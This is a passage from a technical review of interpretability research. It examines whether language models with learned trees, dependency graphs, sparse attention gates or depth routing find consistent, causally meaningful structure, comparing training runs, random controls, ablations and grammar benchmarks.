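Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, reimplemented two models that build trees while judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both learn their trees from that task alone. RL-SPINN reads from left to right, and at each step it either takes in the next word or joins the last two pieces. It learns these decisions with the score-function estimator. ST-Gumbel repeatedly joins the highest-scoring neighbouring pair until one piece remains, and learns with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. For comparison, the study included SPINN, the supervised version of RL-SPINN, which learns from an automatic parser's trees. The team trained each model five times, varying some training settings as well as the random start.

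| Source of the trees | F1 between runs | F1 with left-branching trees | F1 with the Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-SPINN | 92.7 | 95.0 | 13.2 |
| ST-Gumbel | 49.9 | 32.6 | 19.0 |
| SPINN | 71.5 | 19.3 | 53.4 |
| Random trees | 32.6 | 27.9 | 21.3 |

Different training runs of RL-SPINN produce similar trees because nearly all the trees are left-branching. For "Dogs chase small cats", a left-branching tree joins "dogs" and "chase", then adds "small", then "cats". The model can build this tree by joining two pieces whenever it has them, regardless of the words, which makes it roughly equivalent to a network that reads the sentence in order. Its trees match the treebank less well than random trees do.

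ST-Gumbel learned less trivial structures, but they differed between runs. A few patterns were consistent. It grouped the first two words of a sentence into a phrase 77.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random trees, and it usually joined "not" to the word after it, producing the odd phrase "not at" in "not at all". It did not treat prepositions or words like "the" consistently, and it sometimes formed phrases such as "discussed the".

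Even so, ST-Gumbel's best run got 69.5% on the MultiNLI test set, compared with 68.1% for the same network trained to reproduce a parser's trees. Williams and colleagues take this as a sign that the latent trees help, whether or not they are conventional. The benefit can't be large, because a similar network got 68.0% with random trees.

### Three designs, three runs each

Arps and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the newer designs. They trained StructFormer, UDGN and GPST three times each on about 100 million tokens of English from BabyLM, a collection with roughly as much language as a child might encounter. Each model had about 15 million parameters. Automatic parsers produced the reference parses, with spaCy supplying the dependencies.

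StructFormer's three runs had a UAS of 23.2, 25.5 and 14.4, compared with 46.2 in the original paper. UDGN scored about 19.5, compared with 49.9 in its original paper. The next-word rule got 26.3 in Clark's test on *Wall Street Journal* text, although under a different annotation scheme.

Many of the links went to a neighbouring word:

| Run | Attached to the next word | Attached to the previous word | Total |
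|---|---|---|---|
| StructFormer 1 | 31.8% | 48.2% | 80.0% |
| StructFormer 2 | 46.9% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| StructFormer 3 | 51.4% | 31.6% | 83.0% |
| UDGN 1 | 49.6% | 18.2% | 67.8% |
| UDGN 2 | 47.3% | 13.9% | 61.2% |
| UDGN 3 | 48.9% | 13.0% | 61.9% |

Arps and colleagues conclude that the graphs are not similar to trivial ones. That is fair if "trivial" means a single rule applied to every word, but a StructFormer graph in which more than four in five links connect adjacent words is still not far from trivial. It also tends to be disconnected, because adjacent words that link to each other form a loop. Fewer than 7% of the graphs from either design were connected trees.

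It is unclear how closely the runs agreed with one another. Arps and colleagues write that consistency for both designs falls in "a very similar range of around 15 points" of UAS, which could mean that two runs chose the same head for about 15% of words, or that agreement varied by about 15 points between pairs of runs. The first reading is difficult to reconcile with the table. Two UDGN runs that attached words to their neighbours at the rates shown, but were otherwise unrelated, would agree on about a quarter of words, and two such StructFormer runs would agree on about a third.

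In the table, StructFormer's first run attached 31.8% of words to the next word and its third run attached 51.4%, so at least 19.6% of words changed heads between the two runs. The English results therefore show that runs vary, as Arps and colleagues say, but they give only a minimum for the amount of variation.

Stopping training too early doesn't seem to explain the variation between runs. Arps and colleagues compared checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart within each run. After 50,000 steps, successive checkpoints agreed on at least 89% of StructFormer's links and 95% of UDGN's. Each run had mostly settled on its own graph, although small changes could still add up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

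GPST, which builds phrases instead of dependencies, came closer to the parsers. In one run, it had an F1 of 41.1 and found 55.4% of the reference phrases. But its trees also varied between runs. Their F1 against purely left-branching trees was 16.4 in the first run, 29.9 in the second and 39.8 in the third.

### Brackets with a known structure

English has no undisputed parse to compare with, so Arps and colleagues also trained the models on strings of brackets. The correct graph links the two brackets in each pair, so in "( [ ] )" it links the round brackets to each other and the square brackets to each other. Three of the languages, Dyck-1, Dyck-2 and Dyck-64, are named after their number of bracket types. A fourth, Dyck-u, adds an unspecified bracket that can pair with more than one type, much as "fish" can take a singular or a plural verb.

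The table gives the lowest and highest scores of the three runs on strings no longer than those in training. For GPST it shows recall, because GPST must build binary trees and so adds phrases that the bracket grammar lacks.

| Language | StructFormer (UAS) | UDGN (UAS) | GPST (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3.4–6.3 | 7.6 | 46.3–50.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 6.5–17.4 | 62.4–67.0 | 66.2–79.6 |
| Dyck-64 | 7.6 | 71.8–83.8 | 88.0–88.7 |
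| Dyck-u | 3.7–8.1 | 47.6–78.4 | 59.3–68.3 |

UDGN can evidently find a text's structure when that structure is clear. On Dyck-64 it kept most of its accuracy on strings twice as long as any it had trained on, with scores of 70.1 to 83.1. Its low score on English therefore doesn't reflect a general inability to learn links from prediction. With only one type of bracket it failed completely, linking everything to the markers at the ends of the string, perhaps because such a small vocabulary gives the parser little information.

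StructFormer failed because its parser can assign probability to a link from a token to itself, and the model then discards that probability without rescaling the rest. On brackets, most of the probability went to these self-links. In one Dyck-u run, 90% of the link probabilities were below 0.17, so picking the largest meant choosing among nearly equal numbers. StructFormer's runs resembled each other on only one bracket language, Dyck-64, where they attached 91%, 91% and 78% of brackets to the start marker. That structure is trivial, as were the parses on which RL-SPINN was consistent.

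Two UDGN runs on Dyck-u agreed on 82% of links but scored only 49.5 and 47.6 against the true structure, while the run that disagreed with both scored 78.4. A researcher who didn't know the true structure and trusted the majority would have discarded the best parser. Prediction accuracy would not have identified it either, because runs of the same design never differed by more than three percentage points in telling well-formed strings from faulty ones.

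### Why the new scores are lower

Part of the drop from the original scores comes from differences in the test. StructFormer and UDGN were originally trained and tested on *Wall Street Journal* text with punctuation removed and rare words replaced by a single token. Arps and colleagues used more varied text and scored the models against spaCy's parses, so spaCy's errors count against the models. They also chose the training settings using the bracket languages and kept them for English.

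*Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), a thesis that reproduces and modifies StructFormer, allows a rough estimate of how much these changes lower the score. With a vocabulary of word pieces, StructFormer reached an F1 of 52.4 on the Penn Treebank. Trained and tested on a BabyLM collection of 10 million tokens, with reference trees from an automatic parser, it reached 42.9. The 9.5-point drop could come from the different text, the parser's mistakes or both.

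Splitting words into pieces, as in the thesis's example of "Superconcentrates" ("Su", "per", "con", "cent", "rates"), causes another problem. Arps and colleagues saw that the heads of word pieces tended to be other pieces of the same word. They excluded those links and added up the rest, which could be very small. In the thesis, F1 was 51.9 with whole words and hardly changed with word pieces. That comparison overstates performance with word pieces, because a fifth of the phrases in the new reference trees were split words, and StructFormer recovered 87.8% of those. Recall on ordinary phrases fell from about 63% with whole words to roughly 58% with word pieces. The thesis has no such comparison for dependencies.

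Some of the instability that Arps and colleagues found may come from the StructFormer variant they used, which places the parser after several transformer layers. The original parser takes word vectors directly as input. In the thesis, moving the parser to the later position lowered F1 on BabyLM from 42.9 to 32.1, although perplexity improved from 28.9 to 26.6. On the Penn Treebank, placing the parser after the second layer or later made results vary much more across five runs.

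They also took each word's most likely head from the model's probabilities, without requiring the heads to form a tree. This explains the disconnected graphs but not the low UAS, because Shen and colleagues had picked StructFormer's heads the same way, and spanning-tree decoding had lowered UDGN's score.

StructFormer was more repeatable with whole words and the parser in its original place. Across five runs in the thesis, the induced phrase trees had an average F1 of 70.3 with one another, close to the 71.5 that Williams and colleagues found for SPINN, which learned from an automatic parser's trees. The dependency graphs gave only 53.8% of words the same head, with a standard deviation of 12.2. Induced structures can therefore recur to some degree, at least on a million words of newspaper text, though some of the agreement probably comes from links to neighbouring words.

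### One grammar, 96 runs

It is hard to tell from three or five runs how bad the worst case can be. Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, trained 96 copies of one model on the same data, changing only the random seed. The model merges neighbouring tokens step by step until a whole sentence fits in one vector, then tries to rebuild the sentence from that vector, so it is not a language model in the usual sense. The hope is that sentences compress best when tokens are merged along grammatical lines.

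The sentences came from an artificial grammar with 19 words and were at most eight words long, so Kemal and Lieck could list every valid tree and count a parse as correct if it matched any of them. Across runs, the share of valid parses on new sentences ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. A rule that always branches to the right gets 0.42, so some runs learned the grammar perfectly and others did far worse than a rule that ignores it. Changing the model size, batch size and learning-rate schedule didn't remove this variation.

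They then tried to get a good parser from the mixture of runs without using any correct trees. From each pool of 24 runs, they kept the eight whose trees most often matched those of the others, combined their trees by voting on each phrase, and trained a new model on the resulting trees. Over seven pools, the new models' share of valid parses ranged from 0.84 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.93. Voting on phrases worked better than voting on whole trees because good runs often agreed on most phrases of an ambiguous sentence but produced different valid trees.

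The combined trees never beat the best single run in their pool. Two pools contained a run that parsed every training sentence validly, and the vote fell short of that run in both. Combining runs instead reduces the risk of picking a poor one, since nobody can identify the best run without the correct trees. The method still involves some supervision, because Kemal and Lieck settled on eight runs after seeing the scores. They estimate that a rule fixed in advance would have lowered the score by about 0.05 on average.

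The method depends on inaccurate runs making different errors. That assumption held here, where a run's agreement with the others closely tracked its accuracy (rank correlation 0.86). The assumption failed for UDGN on Dyck-u, and the method would have accepted RL-SPINN's left-branching trees. Kemal and Lieck make no claim about natural text.

They also point to DIORA, an older model whose F1 on the *Wall Street Journal* varies by only about half a point between seeds. They suspect that their own model is unstable because it compresses each sentence into one vector, but they haven't tested this. Similar scores also don't establish that different runs find the same structure, because two runs can each match 55% of a treebank's phrases without matching the same ones.

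### The treebank objection

*Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* disputes the assumption behind treebank scoring, that a model ought to find the structure the annotators marked. Treebanks follow particular linguistic theories, so a low score may show only that the induced trees differ from the annotation scheme. The model might have found another grammar that is better suited to predicting words.

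A low score against human parses can partly reflect the choice of reference. Switching between two respected annotation schemes changed StructFormer's UAS by ten points with no change to the model. In Kemal and Lieck's experiment, the final models had an average F1 of 0.78 against the tree that had generated each sentence, and 0.98 against the closest valid tree. The gap arose because the models often chose a different valid tree. Their grammar is unusually ambiguous, with several valid trees for most sentences, so the gap on English would probably be smaller. The choice of reference also can't account for graphs that mostly link neighbouring words and are rarely connected, since no familiar theory of syntax would support them.

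This objection can be tested, however. If a model predicts well because it has discovered a better grammar than the linguists', then retraining it should lead to roughly the same grammar, as Williams and colleagues argue. The test doesn't use human annotations, so one can't blame a failure on the annotators' theory. ST-Gumbel's trees look like candidates for an alternative grammar because they accompany better task results, but two runs share only half their phrases.

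Training runs may produce different structures because several serve prediction equally well. Arps and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that recovering the hierarchy behind a text may be an ambiguous and error-prone process. The bracket results lend this some support, since UDGN's runs on Dyck-u performed about equally well at judging strings but produced very different graphs. This explanation would remove most of the graphs' appeal, because the graph a researcher gets would be a fact about that run, and a linguist couldn't treat it as a discovery about English.

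A language model's grammatical behaviour can stay largely the same when the model is retrained from a different seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested the grammar of language models trained from three seeds under 3,264 conditions. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one percentage point of accuracy for a model well above chance. Induced graphs have so far been much less consistent across training runs, and some of the most repeatable ones are among the least informative.

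A graph that differs between training runs may still be accurate for the model it came from, because two runs could use different links and each depend on its own. Comparing the trees can't show whether they do, so testing this requires changing the links and measuring how each model's predictions change.

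## Whether the chosen route carries the computation

Researchers test whether a model depends on its links by cutting links in the trained model or by training copies with random links. The results depend heavily on which other parts of the model can do the same job as the links.

### What an exact zero guarantees

If a head gives "cats" a weight of exactly zero at some later position, that head passes nothing from the value vector at "cats" to that position. Information about "cats" may still reach the position directly through another head in the same layer or a later one, or indirectly through a third word.

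In the last case, suppose a two-layer, left-to-right model has read "Cats in Rome" and must predict "are" rather than "is". One number in each hidden state marks a plural. It starts at 1 for "cats" and 0 for the other two tokens. For simplicity, each layer has one head, which copies this number unchanged, and the feedforward networks don't alter it. In layer 1, "in" divides its attention equally between "cats" and itself, so its number becomes 0.5, while "Rome" attends only to itself. In layer 2, "Rome" gives "in" a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, so its number becomes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The hidden state of "Rome" now contains the information that the subject is plural, even though "Rome" gave "cats" a weight of zero in both layers.

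Write A₁ and A₂ for the two attention maps. Each layer adds its result to what a position already holds, so together they multiply the starting numbers by

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

where I, the identity matrix, stands for each position keeping its own number. The entry linking "Rome" to "cats" is zero in A₁ and in A₂ but 0.4 in A₂A₁. A zero therefore rules out influence only when no chain of open links, through any heads and layers, joins the two positions. Dependency trees offer little protection of this kind. If words can read along the links in both directions and the model has enough layers, every word in a tree can reach every other.

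Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, counted how many blocked links come back in this way. RhythmFormer estimates a person's heart rate from video of the face, and each of its six attention layers keeps only the highest-scoring regions. One layer set 50.5% of the possible links between different positions to zero. When Chen and Nordling multiplied the six layers' maps together, much as in the formula above, every link that any layer had cut reappeared with a positive value. These links made up about 48% of the product's total value between different positions. The product shows that a path exists but not whether the model sends anything useful along it, so the 48% does not measure how much the cut links matter.

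### Learned gates and random gates

A model may also depend little on which links it selects. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, tested this by adding gates to the attention of a language model with 31 million parameters. In each head, two small matrices turn the hidden states into a score for every pair of positions, and the sigmoid of that score scales the link between them. In the random version, these matrices keep their random starting values throughout training. The table gives perplexities, which compare with 37.32 for the same model with ordinary ("dense") attention.

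| Rest of the model | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together with the gates | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| Already trained, then frozen | 37.29 | 46.86 |

When the gates and the rest of the model trained together for 50,000 steps, learning the gates lowered perplexity by only 2.2%. Removing the gates after training, or replacing their scores with noise, made little difference. With the rest of the model frozen, learning the gates lowered perplexity by 20%, and nearly all the improvement came in the first 500 steps.

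Aquino-Michaels calls the first result routing absorption, meaning that the model adapts to whatever gates it has, so good gates add little. The proposed cause is that the rest of the model has about 80 times as many parameters as the gates. If a random gate halves a small attention weight, training can roughly restore it by raising the underlying score by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Training can also move the information to another head. Because every position uses the same pair of query and key matrices, a single adjustment can compensate for many gates.

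In a version with hard selection, each query kept exactly 64 of 512 positions. Perplexity was 71.22 with gates that were meant to be learned and 71.24 with random ones. Hard selection has a zero derivative, and the program used no substitute for it, so the gates never learned and the similar scores are not evidence of absorption. The small advantage of the soft gates is more interesting because they did receive a training signal.

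The frozen comparison is a weak test of selection. Even an oracle mask, which keeps each query's 64 largest weights, raised the dense model's perplexity to 46.00. The gates reached 37.29, so they can't have been limited to 64 positions, and they could have matched the dense model by leaving nearly every link open. In *SAS*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saw sigmoid gates do much the same on a frozen Qwen3 model, where they drifted towards 1 and stopped distinguishing between parts of the text. In a better test, Aquino-Michaels trained gates to imitate the frozen model's attention and then made them pick exactly 64 positions. Perplexity was 48.83, not far above the oracle's 46.00, so gates can learn a good selection when the model is frozen.

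In the joint result, the learned gates could have opened every link, which would have restored ordinary attention, but the model stayed more than 11 points behind the dense one. Slow or difficult training could explain this gap just as well as absorption could.

The route is still learned when the gates are random, because the model learns where to attend through its queries, keys and softmax. This attention is very selective. In the dense model, the 64 largest weights out of 512 held 90.6% of the attention on average, ranging from 66% to 100% across layers. If the average covers every position in the text, attention spread evenly over the visible words would give about 38%. Most of the selecting had therefore happened before any gate acted. A near-tie between two kinds of gate shows that a second selector added little to the first, but it leaves open how much the first one matters.

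### More trainable layers

Aquino-Michaels also put gates on all 28 layers of the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B and varied how many attention layers could change during 5,000 steps of further training. If absorption occurs, random gates should do less harm when more layers can adapt to them.

| Trainable attention layers | Learned gates | Random gates | Gap in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.71 | 42.26 | 31.55 |
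| 2 | 10.13 | 23.07 | 12.94 |
| 4 | 10.03 | 21.04 | 11.01 |
| 8 | 10.48 | 17.40 | 6.92 |

As predicted, the gap between random and learned gates shrinks, and it does so because the random gates improve rather than because the learned ones get worse. But with eight trainable layers, perplexity is still 66% higher with random gates than with learned ones, so the learned gates helped substantially. In a separate run with gates on a single layer, both kinds ended at a perplexity of 8.80. This is only weak evidence that the choice of gates doesn't matter, because the other 27 layers kept ordinary attention and could carry whatever information the gated layer missed.

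The paper has one author, and its only experiment that trained a whole model jointly used 31 million parameters and one training length. Its gates choose individual tokens for each query, and methods that select whole blocks of text may behave differently. The argument from size doesn't apply directly to the sparse gates that Draye and colleagues trained in GPT-2 and OLMo, because those gates add no parameters.

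### Fully random routes

A stricter control removes the learned queries and keys too. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary transformer with two restricted versions. One keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values but trains everything else. The other, called MixiT, replaces each attention map with a fixed table of random numbers that is the same for every text.

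| Task | Ordinary | Random query and key matrices | Fixed random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the value paired with a key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |

With the fixed random map, perplexity on Wikipedia text was more than twice the ordinary model's, which is strong evidence that predicting words depends on a route that changes with the text. The perplexities are exponentials of the log values that Dong and colleagues report.

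The middle column shows how a random control can fail. Even when the query and key matrices are random, training can shape the hidden states they receive until the matrices produce useful links. Dong and colleagues found that a model with such matrices even forms induction heads. The random gates in the 31-million-parameter model had the same weakness, since fixed matrices computed them from hidden states that training could change. Some of the model's apparent adaptation to a random route may therefore have come from training changing the route. To avoid this, a control has to fix the links themselves or draw them independently of the hidden states.

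Pratyush tested grammatical links on sentiment classification. That task can't show that a model needs its links, because a fixed random attention map does slightly better than learned attention on Yelp reviews.

Copying attention patterns from one model into another can also improve performance. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. They found when a model first solved a task, such as continuing a repeated sequence or naming the right person in a sentence about two people. Then they ran the preceding copy with attention maps taken from the later one. Replacing the maps of 16 heads, with nothing else changed, restored most of the missing ability. Replacing the map of a single head was not enough. Continuing a repeated sequence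 required one head to find the previous token and another to copy.

This shows that the earlier model was missing the route and that the rest of it was almost ready. The test was favourable, because Baherwani and colleagues evaluated one prompt at a time and chose the 16 heads by their effect on that prompt. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that it doesn't matter where a model attends.

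A larger experiment by Li and colleagues gave a less clear result. They trained OLMo3, a model with 7 billion parameters, jointly with a selector that picks 32 blocks of 64 tokens for each query. On general tasks it averaged 43.28, against 43.24 for a version with a fixed sliding window. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, it scored 30.0 against 28.0. A learned route seems to matter mainly when the relevant passage is far away, but the gain may also come from access to more text, since the selector covers 2,048 tokens per query and the window only 512. Comparing the selector with a random choice of 32 blocks would separate the two explanations.

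### Routes through layers instead of words

Attention Residuals, which the Kimi Team introduced in 2026, make another kind of route visible. In an ordinary transformer, every layer's output joins the residual stream with the same weight. Attention Residuals replace the plain sum with a weighted average, which *Depth Memory* (2026) writes as

aₗ = Σᵢ αₗᵢ vᵢ

Here aₗ is the input to layer l, v₀ is the token's embedding, and the other vᵢ are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights αₗᵢ come from a softmax, so they sum to one. This route selects among earlier layers at one position, not among other words. Storing every layer's output takes memory, so a version that uses less, Block Attention Residuals, sums the outputs within each block of layers and chooses among the blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large language model that uses it.

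Because the weights are part of the computation, one might hope to read the flow of information directly from them. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, compared two models with 600 million parameters. One learned its depth weights in training. The other was an ordinary model loaded into the same software, which then assigned weights by a fixed formula. With S sources to choose from, the current block gets

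e³ / (S − 1 + e³)

and the other sources share the rest equally. As S goes from 2 to 8, this falls from 0.95 to 0.74, with an average of 0.84. The measured average was also 0.84. The second model therefore displays routing weights that look meaningful but are the same for every text. Removing the current block hurt this model badly and removing any other source did almost nothing, so its weights even matched causal importance. They still revealed only the formula.

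Javadov's test of the trained model was more informative. It used 200 short prompts that pair names with words. The model then has to supply the word that belongs to one of the names. For each kind of source, Javadov set the weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and measured how much the log probability of the correct answer fell.

| Source | Read by | Average weight | Fall when removed |
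|---|---|---|---|
| Original token vector | Attention | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Original token vector | Feedforward | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current block | Attention | 0.338 | 2.44 |
| Current block | Feedforward | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Latest finished block | Attention | 0.099 | 0.02 |
| Latest finished block | Feedforward | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | Attention | 0.368 | 1.89 |
| Older blocks | Feedforward | 0.083 | −0.19 |

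In the feedforward layers, the current block had well over twice the weight of the original token vector but only about a fifth as much effect. Nearly all the effect of the token vector came from the first third of the layers, and nearly all the effect of older blocks came from attention in the last third. Averaging over the whole model hides both patterns.

Javadov concludes that explicit routing becomes interpretable only when training has shaped it. The experiment supports this for the two models tested, but it included only one of each kind and no intermediate case, such as an ordinary model given routing weights and then trained further. The model with learned routing also answered only 54% of questions correctly, with 25% expected by chance. If removing a source has no effect, the source may still hold information that the model can get elsewhere.

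In attention over words, too, the weight on a position does not reliably show its importance. In the 31-million-parameter model, discarding the 9.4% of attention outside the top 64 positions raised perplexity by 23%. The equivalent cut in Qwen3-1.7B raised it only from 11.52 to 11.57, so the harm depends on the model. Li and colleagues compared a selector trained to predict words with one of the same design trained to copy the full model's attention. The selector trained to predict words kept less of the attention weight in almost every layer but usually gave better answers. Across all layers combined, it also selected more of the blocks that the full model used, because a block missed in one layer can still be selected in another.

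### Cutting single links

A researcher can test whether a model needs a particular link by blocking it and running the model again. The usual method, attention knockout, replaces the link's score with minus infinity before the softmax. *VLA-Trace* (2026) does this in models that control robots from images and instructions. The link's weight becomes exactly zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. In the "Cats in Rome" example, blocking the link from "Rome" to "in" in layer 2 would remove the plural, but it would also raise the weight of "Rome" on itself from 0.2 to 1. Either change could alter the prediction.

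Blocking the direct link from "Rome" to "cats" would change nothing because its weight was already zero, so researchers have to consider indirect paths. *VLA-Trace* blocks links over a window of neighbouring layers so that information can't bypass a block in a single layer, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks them in the last two layers for the same reason. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses windows of four layers and adds a control that blocks other kinds of links in the same layers. A suitable control for a claim about dependency links would block the same number of links over the same distances, but between grammatically unrelated words.

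*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) points out that a change in the prediction still doesn't show what information passed along the link. The method can also miss information that many links carry. If ten links each carry the information that a noun is plural, cutting any one of them may not change the prediction.

The absence of an effect is even harder to interpret, because other components may respond to the cut. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer, a later one appears to take over its function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that the later component was already counteracting the earlier one. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of "are", and a later one always subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds. Together they add 3. Removing the first component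 also removes the subtraction of 2, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The later component seems to have compensated for part of the loss, but it followed the same rule as before.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied a signal's strength instead of deleting it. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 later components responded reliably and roughly in proportion, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. The components were mostly single neurons, so the result may not apply to attention links. If it does, cutting a link would tend to understate its importance, and weakening it in steps would give a better estimate.

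### Random routes and adapted models

Researchers can test random links in two ways, which measure different things. They can replace a finished model's links with random ones, or train a new copy with random links from the start.

| Finished model given random links | New copy trained with random links | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts as well | Predicts as well | The model doesn't depend on the choice |
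| Predicts worse | Predicts as well | The model depends on its links, but others would have served |
| Predicts worse | Predicts worse | The learned choice itself is useful |

The jointly trained gates in the 31-million-parameter model nearly fit the first row. The second row could describe designs such as UDGN, if each training run depends on its own graph. In either test, the random version needs as many links as the learned one, and preferably the same mixture of distances. Otherwise the learned route could outperform the random one merely because it favours nearby words. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) found that a trained selector often picks nearby tokens and the start of the text even when it isn't forced to.

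Researchers also need to measure how good a route is separately from how well the model has adapted to it. Aquino-Michaels trained new gates to predict the 64 largest weights in two frozen models, the dense one and the one that had trained with soft gates. The gates did well in both, with similar F1 scores of 0.842 and 0.804. But when each model could read only the 64 positions its gates picked, perplexity was 48.6 for the dense model and 601.6 for the other. The second model had evidently come to rely on the many partly open links it had during training. Running it with its exact 64 largest weights would show how much of its high perplexity came from the gates' mistakes.

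Using random masks during training did not prevent this dependence. A model trained with a new random mask at every step had a perplexity of 78.2 when the mask was removed, about twice that of the dense model.

Another approach gives the selector its own training target. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a large model in which a small indexer picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. The indexer is trained only to match the main model's attention, while the main model is trained only to predict text. Anyone with the model can therefore check how closely the indexer matches that attention. The main model can still adapt to the indexer's choices, because it then trained on 943.7 billion tokens while reading only what the indexer had picked.

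## What explicit routing adds to probing, and what it costs

Explicit routing and probing can both produce a graph of a sentence, but they start from different models and offer different guarantees.

| | Explicit routing | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the structure | The model, within a form that its designers set | The analyst, through the choice of probe, training parses and decoding |
| What is guaranteed | A closed link passes nothing directly | The model predicts exactly as before |
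| Which models it works on | Models trained or retrained for it | Any model with available weights |
| What it costs | Extra training and usually some accuracy | Annotated parses for most probes, plus control experiments |

Routing offers only a narrow guarantee, because information can take another path and the model may barely depend on the links it selects. Routing might still give better explanations in practice. One way to find out is to run the same test on a learned route and a few standard attribution methods.

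### A gate tested against attention

*Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (Arthanari, Chang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to such a test. Its model, SEWN, has a small stream of two narrow layers and a large stream of four layers copied from BERT. A small network called the gate scores every token. In the hard version, only the highest-scoring tokens enter the large stream, while the small stream still processes the whole text. The gate thus makes a discrete choice inside the model, and its scores also rank the words by importance.

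To test a ranking, the team blanked out the top-ranked fifth of the tokens in each of 200 texts and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. They repeated this with the bottom fifth and with random fifths. A ranking passes if confidence falls significantly more for the top fifth than for a random fifth, and significantly more for a random fifth than for the bottom fifth.

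They also ranked words in an ordinary BERT in three ways. Raw attention uses the last layer's weights between each word and the marker that feeds the classifier. Attention rollout multiplies the attention maps of all layers, much as A₂A₁ did for "Cats in Rome". Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes in small steps from a blank to the real text. The task was PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research.

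| Ranking | Model's accuracy | Fall in confidence, top fifth blanked out | Cost relative to a normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, raw attention | 87.6% | 0.294 | About the same |
| BERT, attention rollout | 87.6% | 0.159 | 1.09 times |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 87.6% | 0.231 | 46.6 times |
| SEWN, soft gate | 83.1% | 0.228 | The same |
| SEWN, hard gate | 82.7% | 0.328 | The same |

All five rankings passed. Arthanari and colleagues had expected the gate to offer something ordinary models could not, but they withdrew that claim. The soft gate did worse than raw attention, which is available in any BERT model. The hard gate did best, but they tested each ranking in its own model, and a smaller model may lose confidence more easily whichever words are missing. That can't fully explain the result, since blanking out the fifth of words the hard gate ranked lowest reduced confidence by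 only 0.006. The clearer benefit was speed, as the hard version ran 6.4 times as fast as BERT.

In a control version, the model picked its tokens at random on every run. Accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, and the ranking no longer passed the test (p = 0.45). Arthanari and colleagues conclude that the learned ranking, rather than the hard cut, makes the gate's scores faithful. But a random selector has no stable ranking, so it was almost certain to fail. The small loss of accuracy is more informative. It suggests the model needs the learned choice only a little, probably because the low-compute stream reads every word anyway. Using a separate BERT's attention to choose the tokens gave slightly higher accuracy than the learned gate (83.1%), but took nine times as long.

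A learned gate does not automatically produce faithful scores either. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, one gate started from a list of function words, such as determiners and prepositions, that it treated as unimportant. Blanking out the lowest-scoring fifth of the text lowered confidence by 0.122, slightly more than the 0.115 from blanking out the highest-scoring fifth. Without the list, the drops were 0.010 for the lowest-scoring fifth and 0.123 for the highest. Accuracy was almost the same with and without the list, so it did not reveal the problem.

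When the team built SEWN from RoBERTa instead of BERT, the gate failed on BoolQ both without a list (p = 0.177) and with lists of every size they tried, for reasons they could not find. Dropping the low-compute stream from the BERT version also made the gate fail on BoolQ, until the team trained the one-stream gate to copy the two-stream gate's scores. An analyst would therefore have to check a gate on each model and task, as with attention. SEWN selects important words, not links between words, so the experiment can't show whether routing reveals dependencies that a probe would miss.

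### The price in grammar and training time

BLiMP, a standard test of grammar, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Arps and colleagues ran BLiMP on the best English model of each design they had retrained, and on a plain transformer of about the same size trained on the same text.

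| | Transformer | StructFormer | UDGN | GPST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 sets | 76.3 | 73.5 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 85.6 | 84.2 | 73.8 | 87.6 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 93.8 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Quantifiers | 64.2 | 62.9 | 64.9 | 69.0 |
| Ellipsis | 80.7 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 59.2 |

The plain transformer did best overall, although it has no parts designed to represent syntax. GPST beat it in four of the twelve categories, including subject–verb agreement, but trailed by more than 21 points on ellipsis (sentences that leave out words the reader can supply). These figures come from one model per design. The comparison with GPST is also rougher than the others because GPST generates text left to right, while the other three models learn to fill in blanks.

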